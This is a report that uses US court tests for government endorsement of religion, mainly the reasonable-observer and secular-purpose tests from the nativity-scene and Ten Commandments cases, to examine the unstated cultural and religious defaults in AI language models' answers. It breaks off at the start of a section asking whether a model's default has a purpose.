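# Using legal tests for government endorsement of religion to judge an AI model's default framings

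## What a default framing is, and why the law on religious establishment is relevant

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, answers questions from people who seldom mention where they live or what they believe. A *default framing* is what the model assumes, mentions or leaves out when the user has given no cue about religion, country or culture. American courts faced a similar problem for about four decades in cases about nativity scenes, Ten Commandments displays and the Pledge of Allegiance. They had to decide whether something official that looks ordinary to most people takes sides on religion. The tests judges devised for those cases are one way to examine the defaults of AI models.

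A default framing may take a particular holiday for granted. In *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) asked an early ChatGPT for ten public holidays, once in Chinese and once in Arabic. Both lists included Thanksgiving. The Chinese list also included St. Patrick's Day, and the Arabic list put Christmas first and the two Eids seventh and eighth.

A default framing may also be a country's law. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) describe someone in Germany or China who types a few words about unemployment insurance and gets the American rules, with no sign that they are American.

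A default framing may also leave out a source of comfort. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in informal trials, models answering everyday ethical questions often suggested talking to a friend, a teacher or a coach, but rarely to a pastor, a priest or an imam. The paper calls this *omissive bias*, a model's systematic failure to mention a relevant perspective.

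The first two examples follow a *majority worldview*, meaning the beliefs, customs and institutions of the dominant group in a named population, here the population of the United States. The third example, advice that never mentions clergy, does not obviously match the majority of any large population, because Wingate and colleagues cite an estimate that between 75% and 80% of the world's people identify with a religion. It may match the habits of people who write advice online or train models. Anyone who complains about a "dominant culture" in a model's answers therefore has to specify the population in which that culture is dominant.

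### Why some framing is unavoidable

Every answer is finite, as Wingate and colleagues point out, so every answer omits something. Most questions also have many acceptable answers. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) used a model to sort 3,580 questions from five collections that researchers use for testing. The model classified about 76% as open-ended and about 18% as lacking information that a useful answer would need. One of the paper's examples is whether coffee is good for you, which depends on whether you have high blood pressure.

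A model can soften a default by asking which country the user means, comparing several countries, or keeping to general principles, but each of these still involves a choice. To ask a question, the model must first decide which missing fact is worth asking about. A comparison of three countries leaves out all the others. General advice on grief may well mention only friends, rest and a therapist and leave out religion, which is the omission Wingate and colleagues criticize.

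Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, compare bias to the vantage point of a photograph, which nobody can erase but a viewer can identify and take into account. Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning*, add that having a perspective is not bad in itself. Both points are right, but some framings are still better than others. A reader in Berlin can see and correct for the framing of a reply that opens with "in the United States", but if the reply lays out American rules without naming the country, she has to know enough law already to notice the mistake.

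### Defaults, stereotypes and opinions

A stereotype ties a trait to a group, while a default can appear when no group is mentioned. *Fabula* (2026), a study of a storytelling tool developed with writers, reports both. When one writer deliberately gave no hint of who the characters were, they came out white and middle class, which is a default. Another writer found that the female characters were timid, quiet and domestic, which is a stereotype. A developer could fix the stereotype and leave the default in place. The usual bias tests would miss the default because, as Wingate and colleagues observe, they look for the presence of a slur, a stereotype or a partisan leaning, and an omission contains none of these.

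A default framing also differs from a stated opinion, which a researcher can record by asking a model, for example, whether a child should learn obedience before independence. Wang and Suresh instead gave models short phrases about public rules and services and noted whose institutions appeared in the replies. A model could decline every opinion question and still reply as though the user pays tax to the American Internal Revenue Service.

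Researchers differ on how much a model should infer from the language of a question. In the holiday study, Wang and colleagues hold that someone who asks in Chinese should get holidays that Chinese speakers keep. Wang and Suresh consider language a poor guide, since immigrants, international students and diaspora families often write in one language and live under the laws of a country that uses another. Their view is safer for questions about law, though the holiday study's approach has some force for questions about festivals. Because language alone doesn't establish a user's country or religion, whatever a model infers from it is part of its default framing.

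### How defaults arise

Developers build a model in stages, and each stage can produce defaults. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, so words that often appear together there are likely to appear together in its output. If "income tax" mostly occurs near the names of American agencies, the model is likely to name an American agency when the question doesn't indicate another country. Wang and Suresh offer this as a plausible explanation of their results but don't claim to have proved it. Plum and colleagues make the same point about festivals, noting that a model's training text probably contains far more about Christmas than about Diwali.

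Better evidence comes from an early version of GPT-3, which Johnson and colleagues studied in 2021, before OpenAI had added much further training. More than 93% of its training text was in English. When they asked it to summarise documents from various cultures, its summary of Australian firearms policy recast the policy as a threat to liberty. Because the model had so little later training, the slant most likely came from the original training text.

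*Later training* uses example answers and people's ratings of a model's replies to make some kinds of answer more likely. If most raters come from one country, their idea of a normal answer can become the model's. In the holiday study, Wang and colleagues counted how many items in each list of ten fitted the culture of the language in use. For languages other than English, the average was 3.1 with an older OpenAI model, 1.4 with ChatGPT and 1.2 with GPT-4. They suspected that safety training, mostly in English, had made the newer models worse, but this was only a guess because the models differed in other ways too. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026), a test of 20 models, found that different models treated the same religions differently and took this as a sign that later training matters. That inference is also uncertain because companies do not all pretrain on the same text.

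Some of this training follows a written document. Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec set out how each company wants its models to behave. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) describes how these documents influence the training examples and the behaviour that training rewards. Wingate and colleagues read both documents, found almost nothing about religion, and concluded that models' silence on the subject is probably an unplanned by-product.

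Finally, a company that puts a model into a product can give it *developer instructions* in a *system prompt*, which stays in place ahead of whatever the user types. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) studies one use of the system prompt, "cultural prompting", which names the culture the model should expect. An instruction can also strengthen a default without mentioning culture. When Wang and Suresh told models to give only one answer, the share of replies from American-built models that committed to a single country rose from about 37% to about 76%.

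Instructions may not fully remove a default, because a model may change the label and keep the content. *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026), an audit of models that adapted mathematics problems for other regions, found that they sometimes replaced a Western holiday with a local one without reflecting how people observe it.

### The legal tests in outline

The First Amendment to the US Constitution has two clauses on religion. The Establishment Clause bars laws "respecting an establishment of religion", and the Free Exercise Clause bars laws against practising religion. The Congressional Research Service's *Establishment Clause Limits on Government Support for Religion* (2025) explains that the Supreme Court has long read the first clause as ruling out much more than an official national church. Courts have used the tests discussed in this report to decide what else it rules out.

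- **1971.** In *Lemon v. Kurtzman*, a case about public money for teachers in church schools, the Court set out the *Lemon test*. A government act needed a secular purpose, a primary effect that neither advanced nor inhibited religion, and no excessive entanglement with religion. An act that failed any one part was unconstitutional.
- **1984.** Justice Sandra Day O'Connor proposed the *endorsement test* in *Lynch v. Donnelly*, a dispute over a city's nativity scene. Under it, a judge asks whether government is sending a message that some citizens are insiders and others outsiders because of religion.
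- **2022.** In *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* the Court said that it had "long ago abandoned" Lemon, and it told judges to go by historical practices and understandings instead.

The *reasonable observer* is an imagined, informed onlooker whose reading of a display decides whether it endorses religion. *Secular purpose*, the first part of the Lemon test, requires a government to have a real, non-religious aim for what it does. *Ceremonial deism* is the idea that some official references to God are so old, general or routine that they no longer endorse religion.

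No new rule has cleanly replaced the old ones. Collis (2026), in *The New and Confusing Establishment Clause*, argues that it is premature to speak of a clear history test, because the Court has not indicated which historical method it wants. The Congressional Research Service likewise found lower courts taking different approaches.

### Why the comparison is tempting

A widely used AI model is like a display at city hall in that people of every faith and of none encounter it. USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* puts the number of weekly users of such tools in the hundreds of millions, and a few models serve most of them. The replies also have the even tone of a reference work. Coan and Surden (2025), writing about lawyers and judges who put constitutional questions to AI, warn that confident and seemingly objective text can mask value choices that a reader does not notice.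 Officials made a similarly objective-sounding claim when they defended a crèche as simply part of the season.

The analogy is far from complete. A chatbot gives each user a private answer, which the user can object to in the next message, whereas everyone who passes a crèche sees the same one and can talk about it with neighbours. And the Establishment Clause binds only governments, not companies.

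### Two kinds of neutrality

Courts speak of neutrality in two senses, and a model could satisfy one and fail the other.

*Neutrality between religions* forbids the government to favour one faith over another. The Supreme Court stated this principle in *Everson v. Board of Education* in 1947. Since 1982 it has held that a law which expressly prefers one denomination is constitutional only if it closely fits a compelling government interest. The Court applied this rule as recently as 2025, when it ruled against a state that had excluded certain religious organisations from a tax exemption.

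*Neutrality between religion and non-religion* is more contested. *Everson* also barred laws that aid all religions, and the Lemon test barred government from inhibiting religion as well as advancing it. But in 1952 the Court said the Constitution does not require government to be callously indifferent to religious groups, and over the past few decades its decisions have tended to allow more public support for religion.

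Both senses carry over to models. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* found that all 20 models it tested failed in the first sense, favouring some religions over others when the subject was conversion. A model that never mentioned any faith could pass the first test, since it would treat every faith alike, but whether it passed the second would still be disputed. Secularism, Wingate and colleagues write, "is not necessarily neutrality". Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) says that more religion in the answers could feel like proselytizing, while none can make secularism the default.

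Users also complain about both the omission and the inclusion of religious references. In *A Humanist Warning to OpenAI*, a post on the company's forum, a user who wanted purely secular emotional support objects to getting words like "blessed" and "divine". This is one person's anecdote, but a developer who added religious references to address complaints about omission would displease this user.

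The two kinds of partiality can occur together. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found that four models, when they had to supply a person's religion, mostly gave "Christian" or "unaffiliated" and rarely or never gave Hindu, Jewish or Muslim. Christians and the unaffiliated are the two largest groups in the United States, so someone could defend the answers as realistic for an American, but they would be a strange guess for a user in India.

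No published work appears to have applied the endorsement test, the secular purpose test or ceremonial deism to a model's answers. The closest is Canopy Forum's *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture* (2025), in which the legal scholar Isaac Barnes May applies a three-part legal definition of religion to effective altruists and other communities with strong beliefs about AI. He also mentions work by Claudia Haupt and Margaret Hu that likens technology firms to a religious establishment. His subject is the people around AI and their influence on policy, not what a chatbot tells a grieving user. McMullan and Frazier apply the First Amendment to the documents that shape model behaviour, but they use its protection of free speech to ask whether government may dictate what such a document contains. Applying the establishment tests to a model's defaults is therefore a new argument by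 analogy, which no court ruling or experiment yet supports.

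## The Pawtucket nativity scene and the reasonable observer

Every December the city of Pawtucket, Rhode Island, put up a Christmas display in a privately owned park in its shopping district. The display had a house for Santa Claus, reindeer pulling a sleigh, candy-striped poles, a Christmas tree, carolers, hundreds of coloured lights, a "SEASONS GREETINGS" banner, and cutouts of a clown, an elephant and a teddy bear. It also had a crèche, a model of the birth of Jesus. The crèche had stood there each year since at least 1943 and cost the city about $20 a year to put up and take down. Local members of the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, sued over the crèche, and two lower courts ruled against the city.

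The Supreme Court reversed those rulings in 1984, five to four. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for the majority that the lower courts had focused too narrowly on the crèche and that a city celebrating a public holiday could depict the holiday's origins. He compared the crèche to the religious paintings in public museums. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, thought the city had given Christians public recognition that it withheld from religious minorities and people who reject religion. *Religious Symbols in Public Places* recounts that critics soon called the result the "two-reindeer" rule, because a crèche seemed to become lawful if it was surrounded by enough secular decorations, such as plastic reindeer.

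Justice O'Connor joined the majority but also wrote her own opinion, which no other justice signed. The Pew Research Center's *The Lynch Decision* describes her opinion as more influential than Burger's, since later courts took their test from it.

### Insiders, outsiders and "objective" meaning

In *Lynch v. Donnelly*, O'Connor (1984) started from the principle that government may not make a person's religion relevant to his or her standing in the political community. If a city endorses one religion, it tells everyone else that they are "outsiders, not full members of the political community", and believers that they are insiders. Disapproving of a religion sends the opposite message, and she considered it equally unlawful.

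She then asked what Pawtucket had intended to communicate with its display, and what the display had actually communicated, regardless of the city's intent. This was how she interpreted the purpose and effect parts of the Lemon test. If the answer to either question was "endorsement", the display was unconstitutional.

She needed both questions because audiences differ. Some people can find out what a speaker meant by looking at the context or asking. Others can't or won't, so they rely on the words alone. A government's audience is always large enough to include both groups. For the second group, she looked to the "objective" meaning of the statement in the community.

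O'Connor sided with Pawtucket on both questions. She thought the city wanted to celebrate a public holiday with its traditional symbols, which is a secular aim. On the message, she compared the setting to a museum. A religious painting in a gallery is still religious, but visitors don't conclude that the gallery shares the painter's faith, and she thought people would view a crèche among reindeer the same way. She also noted that the crèche had apparently caused no political division until the lawsuit.

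The trial judge had found, as a matter of fact, that people understood the city to approve of the crèche's religious content. O'Connor rejected that finding. She wrote that evidence may help, but whether an act communicates endorsement is "in large part a legal question", which judges answer by interpreting social facts. The interpretation that decided the case therefore did not come from any actual visitor to the park.

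### What the observer knows

A year later, in *Wallace v. Jaffree*, O'Connor specified what this imaginary person would know. Alabama already had a law that set aside a moment of silence in public schools, and it passed another that listed voluntary prayer as one use for the time. *Measured Endorsement* (Diamond and Koppelman, 2001) recounts that, in her view, the case depended on how the law would look to an "objective observer" who knew its text, its legislative history and how officials had carried it out. A visitor who saw only children sitting quietly might notice nothing religious, but an observer who knew about the earlier law could see no reason for the new one except to bring prayer back into schools. The Court struck down the new law.

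O'Connor also expected the observer to know the values behind the Free Exercise Clause. An observer who didn't know them might wrongly see favouritism when the government excuses Quakers from military service.

In 1989 the Court ruled on two displays in downtown Pittsburgh. A crèche stood by itself on the main staircase of the county courthouse. An 18-foot Hanukkah menorah stood outside another public building, next to a 45-foot Christmas tree and a sign saluting liberty. The Court held that only the crèche was unconstitutional.

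O'Connor (1989), in *County of Allegheny v. American Civil Liberties Union Greater Pittsburgh Chapter*, distinguished the courthouse crèche from Pawtucket's because it stood in the seat of county government and had no secular figures around it. She considered the menorah a religious symbol too, and disagreed with Justice Harry Blackmun's treatment of Hanukkah and Christmas as parts of one secular winter season. But she thought a reasonable observer who saw the menorah, the tree and the sign together would understand that the city was saluting pluralism and the freedom to choose one's beliefs.

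Only Blackmun and O'Connor thought the Court should treat the two displays differently. Four other justices would have allowed both, and three would have allowed neither.

The longest argument about the observer is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Capitol Sq. Review Bd. v. Pinette* (1995). Capitol Square is a ten-acre plaza around the Ohio Statehouse in Columbus, where groups of all kinds had given speeches and held rallies for more than a century. In late 1993 the state put up its annual Christmas tree and a rabbi got a permit for a menorah. The Ku Klux Klan, a white supremacist organisation, then applied to put up a cross. The board in charge of the square refused, saying the cross would look like an official endorsement of Christianity. The Court ruled for the Klan, seven to two.

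Four of the seven thought the observer's reading did not matter. They reasoned that when a private group puts up a religious display in a place open to everyone on equal terms, the state has not endorsed it, even if someone reasonably thinks it has. O'Connor kept the test and reached the same result. Her observer was now "a personification of a community ideal of reasonable behavior", a phrase from a textbook on tort law, in which courts compare a careless person's conduct with a "reasonable person's". The observer knew that many groups, religious and secular, had used the square, and would read a sign disclaiming state support.

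Justice John Paul Stevens, in dissent, would have asked whether *some* reasonable viewers were likely to perceive an endorsement. O'Connor's observer struck him as "a well-schooled jurist". He wrote that the public also includes schoolchildren, travelling salesmen and tourists, and that it was highly unlikely that they all knew the history of Capitol Square.

O'Connor replied that Stevens's rule would forbid any display that a few passers-by misread, because "there is always someone" who knows only some of the facts and could reasonably perceive an endorsement. Stevens answered that the perception has to be objectively reasonable, which would exclude a zoo visitor who takes an exotic cow as proof that the government approves of Hinduism.

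The cow example covers absurd readings, but the difficult cases involve sensible but uninformed people. Justice David Souter voted with O'Connor, yet he wrote that a person need not be a "dimwit" to think the state had endorsed a cross standing unattended among the government's own flags and statues. The Klan had attached a disclaimer, but Souter described it as a flimsy cardboard sign, and many people driving past would never have noticed it. The underlying disagreement between O'Connor and Stevens was about who should be responsible for that ignorance. O'Connor would have viewers learn the background before they complain, while Stevens would have the state keep religious symbols away from places where people are likely to misunderstand them.

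### Whose eyes?

O'Connor justified her test by the harm that endorsement does to outsiders, but she did not say that a case should depend on how outsiders see a display. Diamond and Koppelman, who defend a revised test and would let courts survey real people, point out that in *Lynch* she relied on no evidence of how anyone but herself saw the crèche. Norman Dorsen and Charles Sims concluded in 1985 that she had looked at it as a "reasonable Christian" would. The constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe wrote that the result often depends on whether the judge adopts an insider's or an outsider's perspective, and that judges can't avoid choosing.

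The Pittsburgh case weakens this charge but doesn't dispose of it. O'Connor voted there against the symbol of the majority faith and for the symbol of a minority one, but she took it as obvious that a Christmas tree is secular. That probably seems obvious to most Americans who grew up with a tree, including those who never go to church, but less so to a family that has never wanted one. Diamond and Koppelman add that her approach can make the alienation worse, because a Jewish citizen who objects to a city's crèche and loses can then read in the newspaper why the court found it unreasonable to take offence.

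Other critics doubted that feelings of exclusion should count at all. Mark Tushnet argued that people who take full part in politics are not excluded from it, and that those who feel excluded have merely lost a fair political contest. Steven Smith added that laws always adopt some people's beliefs over other people's, so somebody will always feel like an outsider. The best answer to both is that religion is a special case. Diamond and Koppelman write that citizens can't all agree on which faith their government should favour, but they could in principle all agree that it should favour none.

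Hill (2014), in *Anatomy of the Reasonable Observer*, sorts the complaints into two groups, that the observer knows too much and that he leans towards the majority's point of view. Judges and scholars have suggested replacing him with a "reasonable victim" or a "reasonable nonadherent". Hill herself had criticised the endorsement test on linguistic grounds in *Putting Religious Symbolism in Context* (2005), but she thinks these attacks on the observer are misplaced. In her view, the real task is to work out the social meaning of an official act, and she would use legal and procedural devices to constrain judges' interpretations. *Pinette* supports her doubts about replacing the observer, because a non-Christian who knew the history of Capitol Square and a non-Christian tourist could both be reasonable and still disagree about the cross.

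### Circularity and the theory of meaning

Michael McConnell, another constitutional scholar, raised a more damaging objection in 1985. An observer who believes in a strict separation of church and state will readily see endorsement where an observer with a different view of the First Amendment may see none. A judge therefore must decide what the Constitution requires before saying what the observer would think. If courts adopted the standard, McConnell wrote, we would learn only that "judges will decide cases the way they think they should be decided".

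Smith similarly argued that members of the public disagree about what government may properly do for religion, and that their opinions about whether it has endorsed religion follow from that disagreement. Diamond and Koppelman argue that the comparison with tort law is not a good defense of the test. In a negligence case, the judge uses the reasonable person to assess somebody else's conduct, such as a driver's, whereas in a case about a crèche, the observer has to answer exactly the same question as the judge.

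McConnell's objection is strongest where the observer has to know some law, as O'Connor required in *Wallace*, and weaker where he has to know ordinary facts. A strict separationist and his opponent should find the same list if they look up which groups have used Capitol Square. Judges have less left to argue about if they agree on what the observer knows, but O'Connor and Stevens never agreed on that.

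Neal Feigenson objected in 1990 that the test relies on a mistaken philosophy of language. He drew on theories of meaning in which words and symbols have no fixed content that determines their message, because the audience helps create it. An official display therefore usually conveys different messages to different audiences. A judge who calls one of them "objective" overrides the unusual and minority readings that the religion clauses were supposed to protect. Feigenson also questioned whether many Alabama schoolchildren knew the legislative history that decided *Wallace*.

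The Klan's cross supports his main point. Stevens thought some people would have seen a message of love in it, some a message of hate, and others a reminder that they did not belong. O'Connor had already conceded part of this in 1984, when she said that listeners may receive a message the speaker never intended. But her account gives no reason to choose one reading when several are reasonable. Stevens's rule avoids the choice by making a display unlawful if some reasonable viewers would see endorsement in it. He still has to separate reasonable viewers from unreasonable ones, though, and two judges may draw that line differently, according to their own views about church and state, so McConnell's objection applies to Stevens as well.

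### Do judges reach the same answer?

Justice Anthony Kennedy called the endorsement test "flawed in its fundamentals and unworkable in practice". He predicted that courts would have to judge each holiday display with "little more than intuition and a tape measure". In *Pinette*, Justice Antonin Scalia asked whether the test meant any beholder, the average beholder or an "ultra-reasonable" one. Even if judges could settle on one, he didn't expect them to agree about what that beholder would think.

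O'Connor replied to Kennedy that all three federal appeals courts to consider a crèche standing alone at a city hall had found that it made non-Christians outsiders. She added that his approach required fine distinctions too. Kennedy would have forbidden only coercion and obvious efforts to win converts, but he accepted that a city could not permanently keep a large cross on the roof of city hall. O'Connor asked whether six months would be acceptable. Scalia, however, could point to a split among the appeals courts over private displays in public squares, which was why the Court took up *Pinette*. Judges could evidently apply the test consistently to a lone crèche in a government building, but much less consistently to anything more complicated.

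In *Ideology "All the Way Down"?* (2012), Sisk and Heise coded 555 votes that federal trial and appeals judges cast in 238 Establishment Clause decisions. In *Cracks in the Wall* (2022), they coded 498 more from the following decade. Both times, they estimated how likely a judge was to side with the person challenging the government, holding constant the type of case and the judge's religion, sex, race and career.

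| Period | Votes | Judges appointed by Democratic presidents | Judges appointed by Republican presidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2005 | 555 | 57.3% | 25.4% |
| 2006–2015 | 498 | 45.1% | 33.0% |

In the first period, a challenger was more than twice as likely to win before a judge appointed by a Democratic president as before one appointed by a Republican. The gap later shrank considerably. For 2006–2015 the margins of error around the two estimates overlap, but the difference is still statistically significant. It is also large for American courts. Sisk and Heise cite a broad study of federal appeals judges by Epstein, Landes and Posner, which put the overall difference between the two groups at about 4.5%.

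These figures don't test the reasonable observer directly, because they cover every sort of Establishment Clause claim, including disputes about schools and religious meetings. Religious symbols accounted for only 17% of the votes in the later study. Sisk and Heise blame the gap on unclear doctrine, which leaves judges to rely largely on their own views about religion in public life. That explanation fits the finding that the strongest influence on votes in the later period was a Supreme Court precedent, the 2011 *Winn* decision, which limited taxpayers' ability to bring such cases. Judges of both parties seem to have followed a fairly definite rule when they had one. The endorsement test gave them much less direction, so McConnell's suspicion looks reasonable, though nobody has measured how much the reasonable observer contributes to the gap.

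### A library's winter newsletter

The Supreme Court abandoned the endorsement test in 2022, and First Liberty Institute (2026), a law firm that litigates for religious liberty, says the reasonable observer has been repudiated. The dispute over what that observer should know is still useful, by analogy, for judging a model's default framing.

Suppose a librarian asks a model to write a short winter newsletter for a public library and gives no other instructions. The reply begins by announcing that Christmas is almost here, invites children to meet Santa and sing carols, and mentions no other holiday.

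Somebody who sees only this reply can't conclude much about the model, because the librarian may have asked for a Christmas newsletter. This observer is like a tourist who sees the Klan's cross and doesn't know who put it there.

An observer who has read the prompt knows that the model mentioned Christmas unprompted. That makes the reply somewhat like the crèche in the courthouse, because it presents one faith's holiday alone. Yet O'Connor considered Christmas a public holiday with strong secular traditions. On her reasoning, a mention of Santa would probably pass the endorsement test, but a sentence rejoicing in the birth of the Saviour probably would not.

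A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single reply may also be a fluke. Suppose someone sends the librarian's prompt 200 times. If 180 replies mention Christmas and no other holiday, the model has a strong default. If 60 mention only Christmas, 50 mention several holidays and 90 keep to snow and reading lists, the librarian happened to get one of the 60 Christmas-only replies.

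O'Connor's observer, who knows how other groups have used the square, would be more forgiving in the second case. Stevens could object that the librarian never sees the other 199 replies. She doesn't, but a developer needs the full count to know whether the model has a habit. O'Connor also accepted that one religious group might dominate an open forum so thoroughly that equal access became a demonstration of approval. A model that mentions only Christmas in 180 of 200 replies comes close to that.

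Finally, the observer might know about the model's training. If he knows that the default probably comes from the training text, he can explain the reply without supposing that anyone wanted to favour Christians. If he learns that the developer instructed the model to prefer Christmas, he has the equivalent of Alabama's legislative history. Both facts are relevant to what the developer intended, but they don't change what the newsletter communicates to a reader, and under O'Connor's test an unintended message still counts. An observer who excuses a default because he knows its technical cause is a poor stand-in for readers. To judge the message, he should know the prompt and the model's usual output, and disregard its training.

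The verdict also depends on who the observer is. O'Connor's observer represents the ideal of a community, such as Pawtucket or Ohio, but a widely used model has users in many countries who share no such community. An observer who represents the American public would probably accept the newsletter, since Christmas is a national holiday and part of the majority worldview in the United States. A Jewish parent in Pittsburgh might not mind Santa but wonder why Hanukkah was left out. Jehovah's Witnesses are Christians who don't celebrate Christmas, so even reasonable Christians would not all react the same way. A librarian in Melbourne, where winter runs from June to August, would object to the reply's accuracy before its fairness.

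Under Stevens's rule the newsletter would fail, since some reasonable readers would feel that it was meant for other people. But a version that listed Christmas, Hanukkah and Kwanzaa would also leave out somebody's festival, and a version with only snowflakes might look to a religious reader like deliberate avoidance. Hardly any newsletter would pass, which was O'Connor's objection to the rule. Her own test would allow more of them, but someone must first choose the population whose ideal the observer represents, and the test doesn't specify how to choose it for a model.

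Library patrons are a further audience. They see the printed newsletter but not the prompt, and they may not know that a model wrote it. They will read it as the library's own message, and a public library is usually part of local government. If the librarian prints the draft unchanged, the model's default becomes an official holiday message, much like Pawtucket's display, and she and the library are responsible for it.

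## The Kentucky courthouse displays and the secular purpose test

O'Connor spent little time on Pawtucket's purpose in displaying its crèche because she accepted that the city wanted to celebrate a public holiday. Two decades later, the Supreme Court had much more evidence of purpose to examine in a case involving two Kentucky counties. The counties had hung the Ten Commandments in their courthouses and, when local objectors sued, changed the display twice and changed their explanation for it.

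### Three displays within a year

In the summer of 1999, McCreary County and Pulaski County put up large, gold-framed copies of the Ten Commandments in an abridged King James translation. People walked past them to pay local taxes, renew a driver's licence or register to vote. According to the opinions in the case, reproduced on FindLaw, McCreary's legislative body had asked for the display to go in "a very high traffic area". In Pulaski, the head of the county government held a ceremony, brought his pastor and called the Commandments "good rules to live by".

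The American Civil Liberties Union of Kentucky sued that November. Within a month, both counties passed nearly identical resolutions calling for a bigger display. The counties added eight smaller documents, each with a religious theme or cut down to a religious passage, such as the words "endowed by their Creator" from the Declaration of Independence. The resolutions described the Commandments as Kentucky's "precedent legal code" and noted that the state's House of Representatives had adjourned in honour of Jesus Christ, "the Prince of Ethics". In May 2000 a federal judge ordered the counties to take everything down.

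The counties hired new lawyers and put up a new version, called "The Foundations of American Law and Government Display", with the Commandments in one of nine equal-sized frames. The contents of the other frames included Magna Carta, the Bill of Rights, the words of the national anthem and a picture of Lady Justice. The counties told the court that they wanted to educate citizens about documents that had shaped American government.

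In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled against the counties, five to four. They had asked the justices to judge only the latest display. Justice Souter, writing for the majority, replied that "the world is not made brand new every morning" and that the counties wanted "an absentminded objective observer". Neither county had repealed its resolution when the third display went up. Lawyers had put forward the educational purpose during the lawsuit, without a vote by either county. The new display also quoted more of the religious text than the earlier ones.

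Souter also found the choice of documents odd. A collection about the foundations of American law left out the original Constitution and the Fourteenth Amendment but included Magna Carta, even its clause about removing fish-weirs from the Thames. According to the accompanying text, the influence of the Commandments was clear in the Declaration of Independence. Souter pointed out that the Declaration derives government's authority from the consent of the governed, whereas the Commandments rest on divine order.

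### How a court recognises a sham

Judges normally defer to the reasons a legislature gives. But under the Supreme Court's *McCreary County v. Am. Civil Liberties Union* (2005), the secular purpose has to be "genuine, not a sham, and not merely secondary to a religious objective". To decide this, a judge looks at the public record available to the observer O'Connor described in *Wallace*, from the wording of an act to the way officials carried it out. A stated purpose begins to look like a sham if it fits the action badly or if officials think of it only after somebody sues.

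Souter accepted that this method would miss an official who hid a religious motive well enough. This didn't trouble him much, because an observer who can't detect the motive doesn't receive a message of endorsement either.

Justice Souter also accepted that the same display could be lawful in one courthouse and unlawful in another. Justice Scalia, dissenting, pointed out that courts had allowed identical Foundations displays in Mercer County, Kentucky, and Elkhart County, Indiana, where officials had no such history. Scalia thought this absurd and said it rewarded counties that kept quiet and took good legal advice. Souter answered with Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's remark that even a dog knows the difference between being kicked and being stumbled over. That answer works for an observer who has followed the dispute, but a visitor renewing a driver's licence would see the same nine frames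 in either county.

### A classroom and a monument

Kentucky had already lost a case about the Ten Commandments, *Stone v. Graham* (1980), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law requiring a privately funded copy in every public classroom. Small print at the bottom of each copy stated that the secular use of the Commandments was clear from their place in Western law. The Court still found the law's purpose "plainly religious", because the text includes commands to worship one God and avoid idols, and the posted copies were not part of any lesson. Courts were still debating *Stone* in 2026, in a case about a similar Texas law.

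On the day it decided *McCreary*, the Court upheld, by five votes to four, a stone monument outside the Texas Capitol inscribed with the Ten Commandments, in *Van Orden v. Perry*. The Fraternal Order of Eagles, a civic group, had donated the monument in 1961, and it shares 22 acres with 16 other monuments and 21 historical markers. The trial court had found that Texas accepted the gift to recognise the group's work against juvenile delinquency.

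Justice Stephen Breyer was the only member of both majorities. According to Teaching American History's *McCreary County v. American Civil Liberties Union of Kentucky*, he thought the Texas monument was more like a museum display, while the Kentucky counties meant to make a statement about a particular religion. He also gave weight to the monument having stood for about 40 years, apparently without a challenge, and feared that removing it would cause the religious conflict that the Establishment Clause is supposed to prevent. The lack of a challenge is fairly weak evidence that nobody minded, though, because suing a state is expensive and unpopular. The two governments' records provide a stronger contrast, because Texas had no resolutions praising Christ and no series of hurried replacements, as the Kentucky counties did.

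### Objections to looking for a purpose

Scalia had attacked the whole search for purpose in 1987, in a dissent about a Louisiana law that required schools teaching evolution to teach "creation science" as well. He wrote that finding out what motivated the people who passed a law is "almost always an impossible task", because a legislature has many members and nobody knows how to combine their motives.

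Koppelman (2002), in *Secular Purpose*, replies that judges don't need to know what legislators privately felt. They can ask what end a law is plainly directed at, which even Scalia thought possible. Koppelman imagines a law that makes it a crime to drive, telephone or switch on a television on the Sabbath. Such a law makes sense only if the Sabbath commandment, as Orthodox Jews interpret it, is binding. The law therefore declares a religious truth, which Koppelman thinks the Establishment Clause forbids government to do. Diamond and Koppelman had started from the same premise about the Clause a year earlier.

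Another complaint is that the rule penalises religious voters. Scalia argued that no court would strike down money for the hungry just because faith moved the legislators who voted for it, and he noted that religious activism had helped to abolish slavery. McConnell worried that the rule treats people whose idea of justice comes from religion as second-class citizens. Koppelman answers that a judge should look at what the law does and says, and ignore who supported it. A law to shelter the homeless would survive even if every vote for it came from a churchgoer. This seems right and answers most of the complaint, though religious voters still can't get a law that has only a religious justification.

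William Rehnquist, then an associate justice, had the opposite worry, that any legislature can pass the test by reciting a secular aim. Koppelman partly agrees. By his count, the Supreme Court had used the rule to strike down only four state laws, and it had accepted some very weak reasons. In *McGowan v. Maryland* (1961), for example, it upheld Sunday closing laws, which had begun as religious laws, because their present purpose was to provide a uniform day of rest.

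The hardest cases for Koppelman are those where government does something kind for a religious reason. Suppose the US Forest Service cancels a logging road because the route crosses a site sacred to Native Americans. McConnell argued that this decision has no secular purpose and would fail the test. Koppelman would let it pass by allowing government to favour religion in general, which he defines as the pursuit of ultimate questions about the meaning of human life, so that even atheism counts. He admits that this makes "secular" a technical term. Williams (2016), in *In Defense of the Secular Purpose Status Quo*, prefers to keep the rule and under-enforce it, which he thinks courts already do.

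Koppelman's defence is convincing for laws like the imaginary Sabbath law, where the religious claim is obvious from the text. It helps less with the third Kentucky display, which could pass for a civics exhibit, so the Court had to infer its purpose from its history.

### Whether a default has a purpose

A county votes to put up a display, but a model's default framing may exist without anyone having chosen it. Applying the secular purpose test to a model by analogy therefore depends on how the default came about.

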